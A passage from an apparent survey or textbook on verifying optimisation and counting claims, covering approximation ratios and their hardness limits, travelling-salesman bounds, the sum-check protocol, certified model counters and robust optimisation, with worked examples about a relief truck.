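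For the ring of five corridors, the relaxation puts neighbouring arrows 144° apart. Each edge contributes about 0.905, for a total of 4.52, so no division can cut more than 4 edges. The random slice cuts each edge with probability 144/180 = 0.8, or 4 edges on average. A client who sees a cut of 4 edges and the bound of 4.52 knows that the cut is optimal, while the worst-case ratio alone would guarantee only 88% of the optimum.

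All three proofs compare the procedure's answer with a number the verifier could calculate: the picked edges, the villages still to gain, or the relaxed optimum. Nobody knows the true optimum of a large problem, so a proof of a ratio has to use a substitute like this. An adviser who has run such a procedure can usually provide that number with little extra work.

### What limits the ratios

Researchers have looked for better ratios for decades. For many problems they can now prove that none exists, unless P equals NP.

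The basic result is the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of the early 1990s. Every true NP claim has a proof of polynomial length that a verifier can test by reading a fixed number of its bits, chosen at random. The verifier always accepts a correct proof, and if the claim is false, it rejects any supposed proof with probability at least one half.

This becomes a statement about optimisation if we treat each bit of the proof as a yes-or-no decision and each of the verifier's possible random choices as a small test. If the claim is true, some set of decisions passes every test, and if it is false, no set passes more than half. A fast procedure that always found decisions passing more than half as many tests as the best set could therefore tell true claims from false ones, and so could answer every question in NP. This means that getting close to the optimum can be as hard as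 finding it.

Later work made such limits exact for some problems. Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 1 − 1/e for coverage problems is NP-hard, so greedy's ratio is the best possible. For vertex cover and maximum cut, the exact limits depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each point of a network needs a colour, and each edge has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because one point's colour determines those of all the points connected to it. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from networks where none obeys more than 1%, and that the same holds for any percentages closer to 100 and 0.

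OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a version in Lean. The next day, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that apparently no human had yet understood it, so accepting the proof is an unusually clear case of relying on a certificate. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists direct proofs, which avoid the conjecture, that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed ratio above Goemans and Williamson's for maximum cut, or any fixed factor below 2 for vertex cover. Before then, according to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the lowest ratio for maximum cut known to be NP-hard to beat without assuming the conjecture was 16/17, or about 0.941, so a better algorithm than Goemans and Williamson's was still conceivable.

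| Problem | Best guaranteed ratio, late 2026 | Room for improvement if P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | 2 | No fixed factor below 2 |
| Maximum coverage | 1 − 1/e, about 0.632 | None |
| Maximum cut | About 0.878 | None |
| Shortest round trip, where detours are never shorter | Just under 1.5 | Open; many expect 4/3 |
| Shortest round trip in a network whose edges all have length 1 | 89/64, about 1.391 | Open; many expect 4/3 |

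These limits apply to the worst inputs in a whole class, so narrower classes can allow better ratios. Buhai and colleagues improve on 0.878 for networks in which no point has more than d edges. The gain is proportional to 1/(d log d), and they show, assuming the conjecture, that this is close to the largest possible.

For other problems, guaranteeing a useful ratio is NP-hard. *Min-CSPs on Complete Instances III* (Chae, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with one rule for every group of k yes-or-no decisions, where the aim is to break as few rules as possible. With n decisions, guaranteeing even a factor of n^0.99 is NP-hard when each rule requires at least one of its four decisions to have a stated value.

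The ratio between an adviser's plan and the best plan can depend heavily on whether it counts rules kept or rules broken. Suppose the best plan breaks 1 rule out of 1,000 and the adviser's plan breaks 10. The adviser's plan keeps 99.1% as many rules as the best plan but breaks ten times as many, so a client who is quoted a ratio needs to know which count it uses.

### Round trips in theory

For the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the usual bound comes from the subtour relaxation. It lets a tour use fractions of roads, subject to two requirements. The fractions at each city must add up to 2, because a tour enters and leaves each city once. For every group that excludes at least one city, the fractions on the roads between the group and the rest must add up to at least 2, which prevents separate loops. Every real tour meets both requirements,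 so the relaxed optimum is a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour.

Christofides's algorithm of 1976 guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest when detours are never shorter than direct roads. Progress since then has been tiny. According to *Metric TSP subtour-LP integrality-gap constant*, a reference page on the problem, the shortest tour can be 4/3 times the subtour bound and is never more than 3/2 − 2.18 × 10⁻³⁴ times the bound. *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (2026) lowers the upper limit slightly. These improvements are too small for a client to notice, but they are of theoretical interest because they show that 1.5 is not a natural barrier.

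A larger improvement came in November 2026, for networks in which every edge has length 1. In *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings*, Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026) reduced the ratio, measured against the subtour bound, from 7/5, where it had stood for 14 years, to 89/64, or about 1.391. In one of their example networks, the subtour bound is 26 and their method guarantees a tour of at most 27. This certifies that the tour is within 4% of the shortest, whereas the ratio alone guarantees only that it is within about 39%.

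### Round trips in practice

In 1970, Held and Karp showed how to calculate a bound whose best value equals that of the subtour relaxation, using only a very simple kind of optimisation. In a small example, a depot is 1 km from each of three villages, A, B and C, which are 2 km from each other. The tour from the depot through A, B and C and back is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 km long.

Any tour must connect the three places other than village A, which takes at least 1 + 1 = 2 km of road, and must also use two roads at A, which takes at least 1 + 2 = 3 km, so every tour is at least 5 km long. This bound is too low because the cheapest set of roads that meets both requirements includes three roads at the depot, while a tour uses only two.

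The remedy is to add 1 km to the length of every road at the depot. Every tour uses exactly two of these roads, so every tour becomes 2 km longer and the shortest one stays the shortest. All roads are now 2 km long, and the shortest structure has four of them, for a total of 8 km. Subtracting the added 2 km gives a lower bound of 6 km, so the 6 km tour is optimal. For a larger problem, the certificate is a list of added lengths, one for each city. The verifier adds each city's length to every road at that city, finds the shortest structure with a fast standard method, and subtracts twice the sum of the list to get the bound.

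With well-chosen charges, the bound is far tighter than its worst-case guarantee. In experiments that Johnson, McGeoch and Rothberg published in 1996, optimal tours through many random points in a square were less than 1% longer than the Held–Karp bound. For problems in a standard test library, the difference was usually below 2%.

Cutting planes and branching can close the rest of the gap even on very large problems. The largest tour proved optimal has 85,900 "cities", which are locations on a computer chip. Helsgaun's search program, which gives no guarantee, found it in 2004. Applegate and colleagues then used about 136 years of processor time, across many machines, to prove that no tour is shorter. In 2025 Cook, Espinoza, Goycoolea and Helsgaun proved the optimality of a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The best known tour of 1,904,711 towns and cities around the world had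 not been proved optimal, but a bound showed that it was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest.

### Coverage problems and optical devices

When an objective has diminishing returns, algorithms also often do better in practice than their worst-case ratios guarantee. Balkanski, Qian and Singer (2021), in *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization*, developed a method for bounding the best possible value in the case at hand. It refines the count of villages still to gain and works for any proposed solution, not only greedy's. On a wide range of real data, they could often certify that greedy and other algorithms had reached more than 90% of the best value, compared with the worst-case guarantee of 63%.

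Bounds are also useful in engineering design, where there is often no worst-case ratio. To design a small optical device, software chooses the material at thousands of points so that light behaves as desired. The equations multiply the material at each point by the strength of the field there, and both are unknown, so the problem is not convex. Local search often finds designs that work well, but it doesn't bound how much better another design could be.

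In *Computational Bounds for Photonic Design*, Angeris, Vučković and Boyd (2019) obtained bounds by putting multipliers on the physical equations. A device with a single point illustrates the method. Let m be the material setting, between 0 and 1, and z the field. Suppose the physical equation is (1 + m)z = 1 and the engineer wants a field of 2, so the error to minimise is ½(z − 2)². Setting m to 0 gives a field of 1 and an error of ½.

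To prove that no setting does better, add the physical equation to the error with a multiplier of 1:

½(z − 2)² + (1 + m)z − 1

For any real design the added part is zero, so this expression equals the error. If we ignore the physics and let z take any value, the expression for a given m is smallest at z = 1 − m, where it equals ½ + m − ½m². This is at least ½ when m is between 0 and 1, so no design has an error below ½.

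In a device with thousands of points and an error of this type, the expression splits into a separate piece for each point. Each piece is smallest at one end of the range of materials, so the verifier has to test only two values per point. In numerical examples with a two-dimensional resonator, the bounds were often close to the errors of the designs local search found, which showed that those designs were nearly optimal.

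The bound can be weak when ignoring the physics gives the field too much freedom. Kuang and Miller tightened bounds of this kind in 2020 by requiring the field to conserve power in each small region of the device, which it does in every real design but may not in a relaxed solution. Gertler and colleagues later showed that many of these problems have a sparse structure, with each equation linking only neighbouring points, which makes it possible to calculate bounds for much larger devices.

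### How to read a loose bound

The size of a gap doesn't reveal whether the plan or the bound is at fault. In each of the networks below, the vertex-cover procedure places 4 guards and its picked edges prove a bound of 2, so the client receives exactly the same report:

| Network | Guards placed | Proved minimum | True minimum | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four corridors in a square | 4 | 2 | 2 | Poor plan |
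| Five corridors in a ring | 4 | 2 | 3 | Both |
| Five points, each joined to all the others | 4 | 2 | 4 | Weak bound |

Looking for a better plan is usually the easiest test. In the square, placing guards only at two opposite corners halves their number and closes the gap. In the network of five points, every search for a plan with 3 guards fails, because any such plan leaves two points without guards and the edge between them unwatched. But a failed search, like agreement between two solvers, is only weak evidence that the plan is good. A failed search is more informative if it started from several very different plans.

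The other test is to tighten the relaxation. For the five points, the best weights on the edges give a bound of 2.5, which rounds up to 3. This bound can be improved because any three points joined to each other need at least 2 guards. The network has ten such triangles, and each point belongs to six of them. Adding up the ten requirements shows that six times the number of guards is at least 20, so at least 4 guards are needed and the plan was already optimal. If several rounds of tightening hardly move a bound, that suggests the plan can be improved, though it doesn't prove it.

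A known worst-case gap can sometimes show that a tour isn't optimal. Since the shortest tour is never more than 1.5 times the subtour bound, a tour that is 60% above the bound can't be optimal, and some other tour must be at least 6% shorter. A tour that is 20% above the bound could be poor or optimal. *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026) studies instances that include some whose shortest tours approach 4/3 of the bound.

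When a problem is too large to solve exactly, a client can ask for exact solutions to smaller versions with the same structure, such as one district instead of the whole country. If the true optimum is about 8% above the relaxed bound in each of ten districts, a national plan that is 9% above its bound is probably close to optimal. If the bound is nearly exact in every district, most of the 9% is probably waste, and further search is worthwhile. This is only an estimate, because roads between districts may affect the national bound in ways the district versions don't show. The certified claim is still that the national plan is at most 9% above the minimum.

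## Verifying counts and expected values with the sum-check protocol

Some claims about a plan concern a total over many cases. Suppose the relief truck has to cross two rivers. Let a mean that the bridge over the first river is open, and c that the bridge over the second is open. Let b mean that a ferry is running that can carry the truck across either river. The trip succeeds if (a or b) and (b or c). The three conditions give eight cases, and the trip succeeds in five: the four with the ferry, and the one without it in which both bridges are open.

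With 60 conditions there would be more than 10^18 cases, too many for a client to check. Pointing to a successful case proves only that the total is at least one. The sum-check protocol lets a prover convince a verifier of the exact total in a short conversation, with a tiny chance of error. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced it in 1990. Jauregui and Miyamoto (2026) write in *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* that it revealed interactive proofs to be far more powerful than researchers had believed. It led to Shamir's theorem that interactive proofs can verify the answer to every yes-or-no question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory.

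### From a formula to a polynomial

The first step is to turn logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, use these rules:

- "not p" becomes 1 − p
- "p and q" becomes pq
- "p or q" becomes p + q − pq.

The condition for a successful trip becomes

g(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab)(b + c − bc).

This polynomial equals 1 in the five successful cases and 0 in the other three, so its sum over all eight cases is 5. It also has values at inputs that match no real scenario, such as a = 10, and the protocol depends on these values.

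Both parties calculate modulo a prime, here 1,009, which means they keep only the remainder after dividing by it. So 1,010 counts as 1, and −130 counts as 879. This keeps the numbers short and gives the verifier a finite range to draw random numbers from. The prime must be larger than the largest possible total, or two different totals could have the same remainder.

Modulo a prime, a polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d zeros, unless all its coefficients are zero. This can fail when the modulus is not prime. For example, 3X has degree 1 but is zero modulo 6 at 0, 2 and 4. The difference between two polynomials is zero wherever they agree, so two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points modulo a prime. Two different quadratics modulo 1,009 therefore disagree at 1,007 or more of the 1,009 points, so evaluating them at a random point almost always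 shows that they differ.

Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing*, explains how two people can use this fact to compare files, for example files of a million bits each. Each person treats the bits of their file as the coefficients of a polynomial. One person picks a random number modulo a prime just above 10^12 and sends the other that number and the value of their polynomial there. This message takes about 80 bits. If the files differ, the two polynomials have the same value at that number with a probability of at most about one in a million.

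### The protocol step by step

The prover claims that the total is 5. The verifier checks this one condition at a time.

In round one, the prover leaves a as an unknown, X, and adds up g over the four combinations of b and c. Without the ferry, the two terms are 0 and X. With the ferry, both terms are 1. The prover therefore sends the polynomial X + 2. The verifier evaluates it at 0 and 1, getting 2 and 3, and confirms that they add up to 5. To test whether X + 2 is the right polynomial, the verifier picks a random number, 10, where X + 2 equals 12. The verifier must now check that g adds up to 12 over b and c when a is 10.

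In round two, the prover leaves b as an unknown, Y, and sums g over c. The result is (10 − 9Y)(Y + 1) = −9Y² + Y + 10. In round three, only c is left, so the prover treats it as an unknown, Z, and sends 78Z − 104.

| Round | Prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 | Required total | Random number | Value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X + 2 | 2 and 3 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | −9Y² + Y + 10 | 10 and 2 | 12 | 4 | −130 |
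| 3 | 78Z − 104 | −104 and −26 | −130 | 6 | 364 |

Finally, the verifier calculates g at the three random numbers without the prover's help:

g(10, 4, 6) = (10 + 4 − 40)(4 + 6 − 24) = (−26)(−14) = 364.

This matches the last value in the table, so the verifier accepts. The verifier has calculated g only once. With 60 conditions, the protocol would take 60 rounds, and the verifier would still calculate g only once.

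### A prover who claims 6

Suppose the prover claims that the trip succeeds in six cases. The true polynomial, X + 2, would fail the first check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. The prover has to send another polynomial, such as 2X + 2, whose values there are 2 and 4. The two polynomials agree only at X = 0. When the verifier picks 10, the value is 22 instead of the true 12, so the prover has to defend another false total.

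In round two, the prover might send −19Y² + 21Y + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22. This polynomial agrees with the true one at 0 and 2, but the verifier chooses 4, where it equals −210 instead of −130. In round three, the prover can send −2Z − 104, which passes the check because its values at 0 and 1, −104 and −106, add up to −210. It agrees with the true polynomial only at 0. The verifier chooses 6, where it equals −116, then calculates g(10, 4, 6) = 364 and rejects the claim because the two values differ.

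This prover would have succeeded if the verifier had picked 0 in any round, or 2 in round two. The false polynomial would then have had the right value, so the prover could have answered truthfully from there on.

The verifier must draw each random number only after receiving the polynomial. A prover who knew that the first number would be 10 could have sent the false polynomial 532X + 746. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 2,024, which is 6 modulo 1,009, and its value at 10 is 12, the same as the true polynomial's. The verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is higher than g allows, because a false polynomial of high degree could agree with the true one at almost every point.

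### The soundness error

To get a false total accepted, a prover has to be lucky in at least one round. The true polynomials have degrees 1, 2 and 1, because b appears in both factors of g, while a and c appear in only one each. A false polynomial of the same degree agrees with the true one at no more than that many points. The chance of success is therefore at most

1/1009 + 2/1009 + 1/1009 = 4/1009,

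or about 0.4%. In general, the soundness error is at most the sum of the degrees in the separate variables divided by the prime. With the prime 2^61 − 1, which Couillard and colleagues use because calculations with it are fast on ordinary computers, the error for this example is about 2 in 10^18.

This limit holds however much computing power the prover has and does not rely on cryptography. A verifier who wants a smaller error can use a larger prime or repeat the protocol with new random numbers. Two runs modulo 1,009 would reduce the error from 0.4% to about 0.0016%.

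The number of rounds can matter when each message takes time to arrive. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (Levrat, Medevielle and Nardi, 2025) halves the set of variables in each round, which reduces the number of rounds from the number of variables to roughly its logarithm. The prover has to handle polynomials in many variables, which are too long to send, so the practical version relies on cryptographic commitments.

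### Probabilities and payoffs

An expected value is a total in which each case has a weight. Suppose the first bridge is open with probability 0.4, and the ferry and the second bridge are each available with probability 0.5, all independently. Counting probabilities in tenths keeps the numbers whole. The first bridge then has weight 4 if it is open (a = 1) and 6 if it is closed (a = 0), so its weight is given by the polynomial 4a + 6(1 − a) = 6 − 2a. The ferry and the second bridge each have weight 5 whether or not they are available. The weight of a case is the product of these three weights, and the weights of all eight cases add up to 1,000.

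The protocol can now check the total of 25(6 − 2a)g(a, b, c). In round one, the prover sends 25(6 − 2X)(X + 2), which equals 300 at both 0 and 1. The successful cases therefore have a total weight of 600 out of 1,000, so the trip succeeds with probability 0.6. If the truck carries four medical kits with a total benefit of 20, and delivers nothing when the trip fails, the expected benefit is 12. The weights raise the degree in a from 1 to 2, so the soundness error becomes 5/1009.

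If the benefit varies from case to case, a polynomial for the benefit replaces g. The conditions need not be independent. If storms tend to close both bridges, the model can include a fourth condition for a storm and make the bridges' weights depend on it. The protocol verifies only the calculation, so the client still has to decide whether the probabilities are realistic.

Sometimes the client needs no prover. Multiplying out g and replacing b² with b, which makes no difference when b is 0 or 1, gives

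b + ac − abc.

This polynomial is multilinear, meaning that no variable is raised to a power above 1. If conditions are independent, the probability that several hold together is the product of their probabilities. The client can therefore substitute the three probabilities into the polynomial and get 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6. Setting all three variables to ½ gives 5/8, the share of successful cases. The original g would give 9/16, which is wrong because g contains b².

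If a payoff is already a multilinear polynomial over independent conditions, one evaluation like this is enough. But multiplying out a long formula can produce exponentially many terms. If the adviser multiplies it out and supplies a short result, the client needs evidence that the result matches the original formula.

### Proving that no plan is better

The same protocol can certify optimality. The prover uses it to show that zero plans satisfy a formula that is true of every feasible plan with a value above v.

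For the truck with whole kits, three binary digits can represent the number of medical kits, x, and two can represent the number of food kits, y, which gives 32 combinations. The formula requires 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6 and 5x + 4y ≥ 21. A proof that no combination satisfies it shows that 20 is the highest possible benefit, since a load of four medical kits achieves 20. The protocol can also prove how a plan ranks. For example, exactly two of the 13 feasible loads have more benefit than two kits of each kind.

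The length of the conversation depends on the number of variables and their degrees. With 100 variables and a degree of at most 3 in each, the prover sends about 400 numbers, even if a solver's proof log for the same claim would fill terabytes. Many such claims are expected to have no short written proof that leaves no doubt, but the conversation can be short because the verifier asks random questions and accepts a small risk of error. Wang's survey explains how the sum-check protocol gives every claim in coNP an interactive proof. Jauregui and Miyamoto use it to prove that a network can't be coloured with k colours so that neighbours always differ, by showing that the number of valid colourings is zero.

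The verifier would accept a false claim that no better plans exist if the number of better plans were a multiple of the prime, because the remainder would be zero. With 100 yes-or-no decisions there can be up to 2^100 plans, so 2^61 − 1 is too small to rule this out. The verifier can use a larger prime or, as Couillard and colleagues suggest for large counts, choose the prime at random after the prover has stated the total. A positive number up to 2^100 has at most one prime factor of 61 binary digits, so a random prime of that length is very unlikely to divide it.

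Writing the formula can also take work. Adding numbers in binary involves long chains of carries, and combining many such steps can produce a polynomial of very high degree. A standard remedy is to make each intermediate result an extra yes-or-no variable. The original decisions determine all of these variables, so the total stays the same, but the protocol needs more rounds.

### What the prover has to do

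The prover's work is the main obstacle. To find the first polynomial directly, the prover has to add up g over every combination of the remaining conditions, which means more than 10^17 terms when there are sixty conditions. Wang notes that an honest prover for a general formula needs more than polynomial time. A solver that proves optimality by branch and bound avoids most combinations, but the prover can't easily use the same shortcuts, because they apply to real plans and the verifier asks about values such as a = 10, which don't describe a real plan.

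The payoff must also be an explicit formula or circuit, because in the last step the verifier calculates it at a point that isn't a real scenario. A simulator that accepts only open or closed bridges can't evaluate such a point. Someone would first have to rewrite the simulator as arithmetic, a step that general-purpose proofs of computation also include before the sum-check protocol.

Couillard and colleagues made the prover practical for one family of methods. Their solver, blic, uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are flow charts that ask about one condition at a time and merge identical parts. A BDD for the trip first asks whether the ferry is running. If it is, the trip succeeds. If not, the diagram asks about the first bridge and then the second. At each question about a condition x, the value is

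(1 − x) × (value after "no") + x × (value after "yes").

This gives b + (1 − b)ac, the same multilinear polynomial as before. The rule works for x = 10 as well as for 0 and 1, so the prover can answer the verifier by going through the diagram once.

The verifier in this system uses a variant of sum-check. It starts from the claimed value with every variable set to ½ and works backwards through the formula, with extra steps that account for the removal of squares. Couillard and colleagues found that the polynomials for these extra steps correspond to intermediate stages in combining two BDDs, so the solver computes them anyway.

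Blic solved 96 of 172 problems of the kind "for every move there is a winning reply" within ten minutes each. The best competing solver, which produced no certificates, solved 98. Certification took about 2.8 times as long as computing the BDDs. The soundness error never exceeded about one in 800 million.

On the largest instances of a domino game, blic took about 25 seconds, the two sides exchanged 132 megabytes, and the verifier needed about one second. An earlier BDD solver that writes ordinary proofs took about 80 minutes, produced 7.5 gigabytes, and needed about 90 minutes of checking. The earlier solver and its checker were written in Python, which explains part of the difference in time. BDDs can become exponentially large, and solvers based on them do poorly on many problems with many variables.

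#### Later interactive provers

Later papers develop interactive provers for other methods of showing that a formula has no solutions. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) covers the Davis–Putnam procedure, an early method that is several orders of magnitude slower than current ones. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) covers any proof by resolution, the basic rule behind modern logic solvers. Its verifier's work grows in proportion to the size of the formula, even if the proof is exponentially longer.

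In tests by Czerner and colleagues on formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary proof checker, but the provers took about 150 times as long as a solver. The protocol also needs either two provers that can't exchange information or one whose answers to certain questions don't depend on what the verifier asked before. The verifier can't check either condition, so Czerner and colleagues recommend the protocol for catching mistakes, not for protecting against a dishonest prover.

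An AI adviser would have to carry out such a protocol correctly. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, tested language-model agents as provers of true claims. Of 40 cases that required several rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier in an average of 21, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra in 9. Some failures occurred because the agent mishandled the protocol or ran out of time. Terra's score rose to 22 when it was told how each problem had been constructed and given a strategy for solving it. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better. Every claim in the test was true, so a rejection showed only that the agent had failed to prove the claim.

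### Certified model counters

Model counters are programs that count the ways to make a formula true, and some can also write a certificate of the result. Checking the certificate requires no interaction with the prover and leaves no probability of error, but the certificate can be very large.

Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues developed a certificate format called CPOG in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025). The counter first rewrites the formula so that the alternatives in an "or" can never be true together and the parts of an "and" share no conditions. It can then add the counts of the alternatives and multiply the counts of the parts. The condition for the trip becomes "the ferry is running, or it is not running and both bridges are open". This gives 4 + 1 = 5 cases, or a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The certificate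 contains the rewritten formula and a proof that it is equivalent to the original, and a formally verified program can check both.

Bryant and colleagues tested the method on 180 formulas from a 2022 competition. The counter D4 finished 123 of them, and 111 of these results passed the full check. For seven others, the team could prove only that every case satisfying the rewritten formula also satisfies the original, so the count is a lower bound. Producing and checking a certificate typically took 12.5 times as long as running D4.

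Bryant and colleagues also compare CPOG with two earlier systems. MICE certifies only unweighted counts and handles large problems less well. CD4 was generally faster than CPOG, but its checker could accept a wrong result. For example, the formula "x₁ or x₃" is true in six of the eight cases for three variables. Adding "x₂ or not x₃" leaves only four, but CD4's checker allowed this because the addition cannot remove every solution. Proof logs for optimisation can safely use rules that discard plans but keep at least one of the best, whereas counting requires rules that preserve every solution.

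In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) converted CPOG certificates into theorems in Lean. They proved that there are exactly 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids where each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. The proof combines 737 separate counts and uses 7.9 terabytes of certificates. Lean took about 90 hours to check it. They also turned 96 of the 180 competition formulas into theorems.

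The trusted base should include the checker, which can also contain errors. Bryant and colleagues had run D4 thousands of times without finding a wrong result, but Fichte and Szeider found that the fast, unverified CPOG checker reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates. Correcting one line of its code fixed the error. They also found that the verified checker relied on two unproved statements, and they supplied proofs that removed this dependence.

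The list of conditions is also part of the claim. Listing a condition that does not appear in the formula doubles the count, because each solution is then counted once with that condition true and once with it false.

### Approximate counts and lower bounds

Many decisions don't need an exact count. ApproxMC, a widely used approximate counter, estimates the number of solutions by adding random parity constraints. Each constraint requires the number of "yes" answers in a random set of the yes-or-no decisions to be even or odd, depending on a coin toss. On average, each constraint removes half of the remaining solutions. If 50 solutions are left after 20 constraints, the estimate is 50 × 2^20, or about 52 million. ApproxMC repeats this several times and reports the median.

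*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) certifies these estimates in two parts. A one-time proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that the method gives an answer within a chosen factor of the true count with at least a chosen probability. A checker then confirms the crucial steps of each run, including proofs that the small groups the counting program counted contain no further solutions. With the same time and memory limits as the counting program, the checker fully certified 84.7% of the runs that produced certificates.

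The random bits must come from a source the client trusts, because a prover who could choose them might pick constraints that leave unusually few solutions. Even with good random bits, an accepted certificate shows only that the program followed the method. If the chosen probability is 90%, up to one run in ten can give an estimate outside the promised range, and the client can't tell from the certificate which runs those are. While developing the checker, the team found a bug in the underlying solver and a slight bias in how ApproxMC drew its random bits. Users had reported neither problem.

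*Auditable Algorithms for Approximate Model Counting* (2023) studies approximate counting algorithms that make no random choices. It proves that a counting algorithm can supply a certificate with far fewer variables if it does harder computation, but the paper's algorithms assume access to subroutines for problems that are probably even harder than those in NP.

A simpler protocol, which Goldwasser and Sipser published in 1986, can verify a lower bound on the number of solutions. Suppose an adviser claims that at least 1,024 plans meet a client's requirements. The client chooses a random rule that assigns every possible plan to one of 2,048 boxes, picks a box at random, and asks for a suitable plan in that box. If the claim is true, such a plan exists with probability at least 37.5%. If there are at most 512 suitable plans, the probability is at most 25%. The client repeats this 1,000 times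 with new random choices and accepts the claim if the adviser finds a plan at least 313 times. The chance of a wrong verdict is below 1 in 2,000 in either case.

The client only has to test individual plans, so a simulator is enough, without being converted into a polynomial. However, the protocol can't distinguish 1,024 suitable plans from 900, and it can't prove an upper bound, because an adviser can always pretend not to have found a plan. It is most useful when suitable plans are a tiny share of all possible plans. If they are common, the client can estimate their share by testing random plans without the adviser's help.

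| Method | What it certifies | Main cost to the prover | Main cost to the verifier | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sum-check | Exact total, with or without weights | Usually exponential | One round per variable and one evaluation | Small soundness error |
| blic (Couillard and colleagues) | Exact count | Building and evaluating BDDs, which can become very large | A conversation whose length depends on the formula | Small soundness error |
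| CPOG (Bryant and colleagues) | Exact count, with or without weights | Rewriting the formula and proving equivalence | Reading the whole certificate, sometimes many gigabytes | Errors in the trusted base |
| Certified ApproxMC (Tan and colleagues) | Count within a chosen factor | Repeated searches for solutions | Checking proofs for the crucial searches | Unlucky or untrustworthy random bits |
| Goldwasser–Sipser | Lower bound, to within a factor of about 2 | Finding a solution in each chosen box | Testing the solutions supplied | Small error, reduced by repetition |

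## Guarantees when the data are uncertain

The certificates so far treat the data as exact. Suppose a medical kit, listed at 6 units, can weigh up to 7, depending on what the supplier puts in it. The best load of whole kits, four medical kits and no food kits, could then weigh 28 units and exceed the truck's limit of 24. The proof that this load is optimal is still correct, but it applies only when medical kits weigh exactly 6 units.

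Optimal plans are especially vulnerable to errors like this because they tend to use up the limits that matter, leaving no room for a mistake. Two kits of each kind is a worse load if the data are right, but it weighs 20 units, or 22 if medical kits weigh 7.

Robust optimisation looks for the best plan that meets the constraints for every value of the data in a stated range, called the uncertainty set. If a medical kit weighs between 6 and 7 units, only the heaviest case matters, because the number of kits can't be negative, so the weight limit becomes 7x + 4y ≤ 24. With fractional kits, the best load is 2.4 medical kits and 1.8 food kits, with a benefit of 12 + 7.2 = 19.2. Multipliers of 0.6 on the new weight limit and 0.8 on packing time prove this, because they give 5x + 4y ≤ 14.4 + 4.8 = 19.2.

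If only whole kits can be loaded, the best robust load is two of each kind, with a benefit of 18. Four medical kits are too heavy, and three leave no room for a food kit, so a load with three has a benefit of only 15. With at most two medical kits, the benefit is 3x + 2(x + 2y), which is at most 6 + 12 = 18.

The price of robustness is the fall in benefit from 21 to 19.2, or about 9%. If only whole kits are allowed, the benefit falls from 20 to 18, or by 10%.

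### How much damage small errors can do

The possible error in the truck example is about 17% of the listed weight, but much smaller errors can ruin a plan. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) looked at one constraint in an industrial linear program with 1,000 variables. Most of its coefficients were numbers such as 8.598819, which nobody is likely to have measured to seven digits. When they changed these coefficients by at most 0.01%, the solver's optimal plan could miss the constraint's required value by 450%.

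The required value was about 23, so a 450% violation is about 105 units. For errors of 0.01% to add up to that much, the absolute values of the terms in the constraint must sum to at least a million. The plan therefore relied on large positive and negative terms cancelling almost exactly.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested how common this is by applying random errors of 0.01% to 90 problems from the NETLIB library. In 13 of them, the optimal plan violated some constraint by more than 50%. But plans that could withstand errors of 0.1% had objective values at most 1% worse than those of the optimal plans.

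Errors in carrying out a plan have the same effect as errors in the data. In another of their examples, an engineer sets the strengths of an antenna's 40 rings to pick up as little as possible from unwanted directions. The optimal design had an unwanted signal of 0.018, compared with a wanted signal of about 1. With random errors of up to 0.1% in the ring settings, the unwanted signal rose to between 97 and 536 in 100 simulated antennas. A robust design had an unwanted signal of 0.065 without errors and stayed below 0.066 with the same errors.

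### Turning "for every value" into a finite list

An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many data values, so a verifier can't test them one by one. Duality removes this difficulty. Suppose the constraint a·x ≤ b must hold for every list of coefficients a that satisfies Pa ≤ p. For a fixed plan x, the largest possible value of a·x is the optimum of a linear program in which the data are the unknowns. Multipliers ξ ≥ 0 with Pᵀξ = x and p·ξ ≤ b prove that this optimum is at most b, because for every a in the set

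a·x = ξ·(Pa) ≤ ξ·p ≤ b.

If the set is bounded and not empty, strong duality guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the plan is safe. A solver can therefore treat ξ as extra decision variables and replace the infinite list of constraints with a finite one.

For example, suppose that both kinds of kit can be too heavy, by s units for a medical kit and t for a food kit, and that s + t is at most 1. Let z be a number at least as large as both x and y. The extra weight, sx + ty, is then at most (s + t)z, which is at most z. Three constraints cover every case:

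- z ≥ x
- z ≥ y
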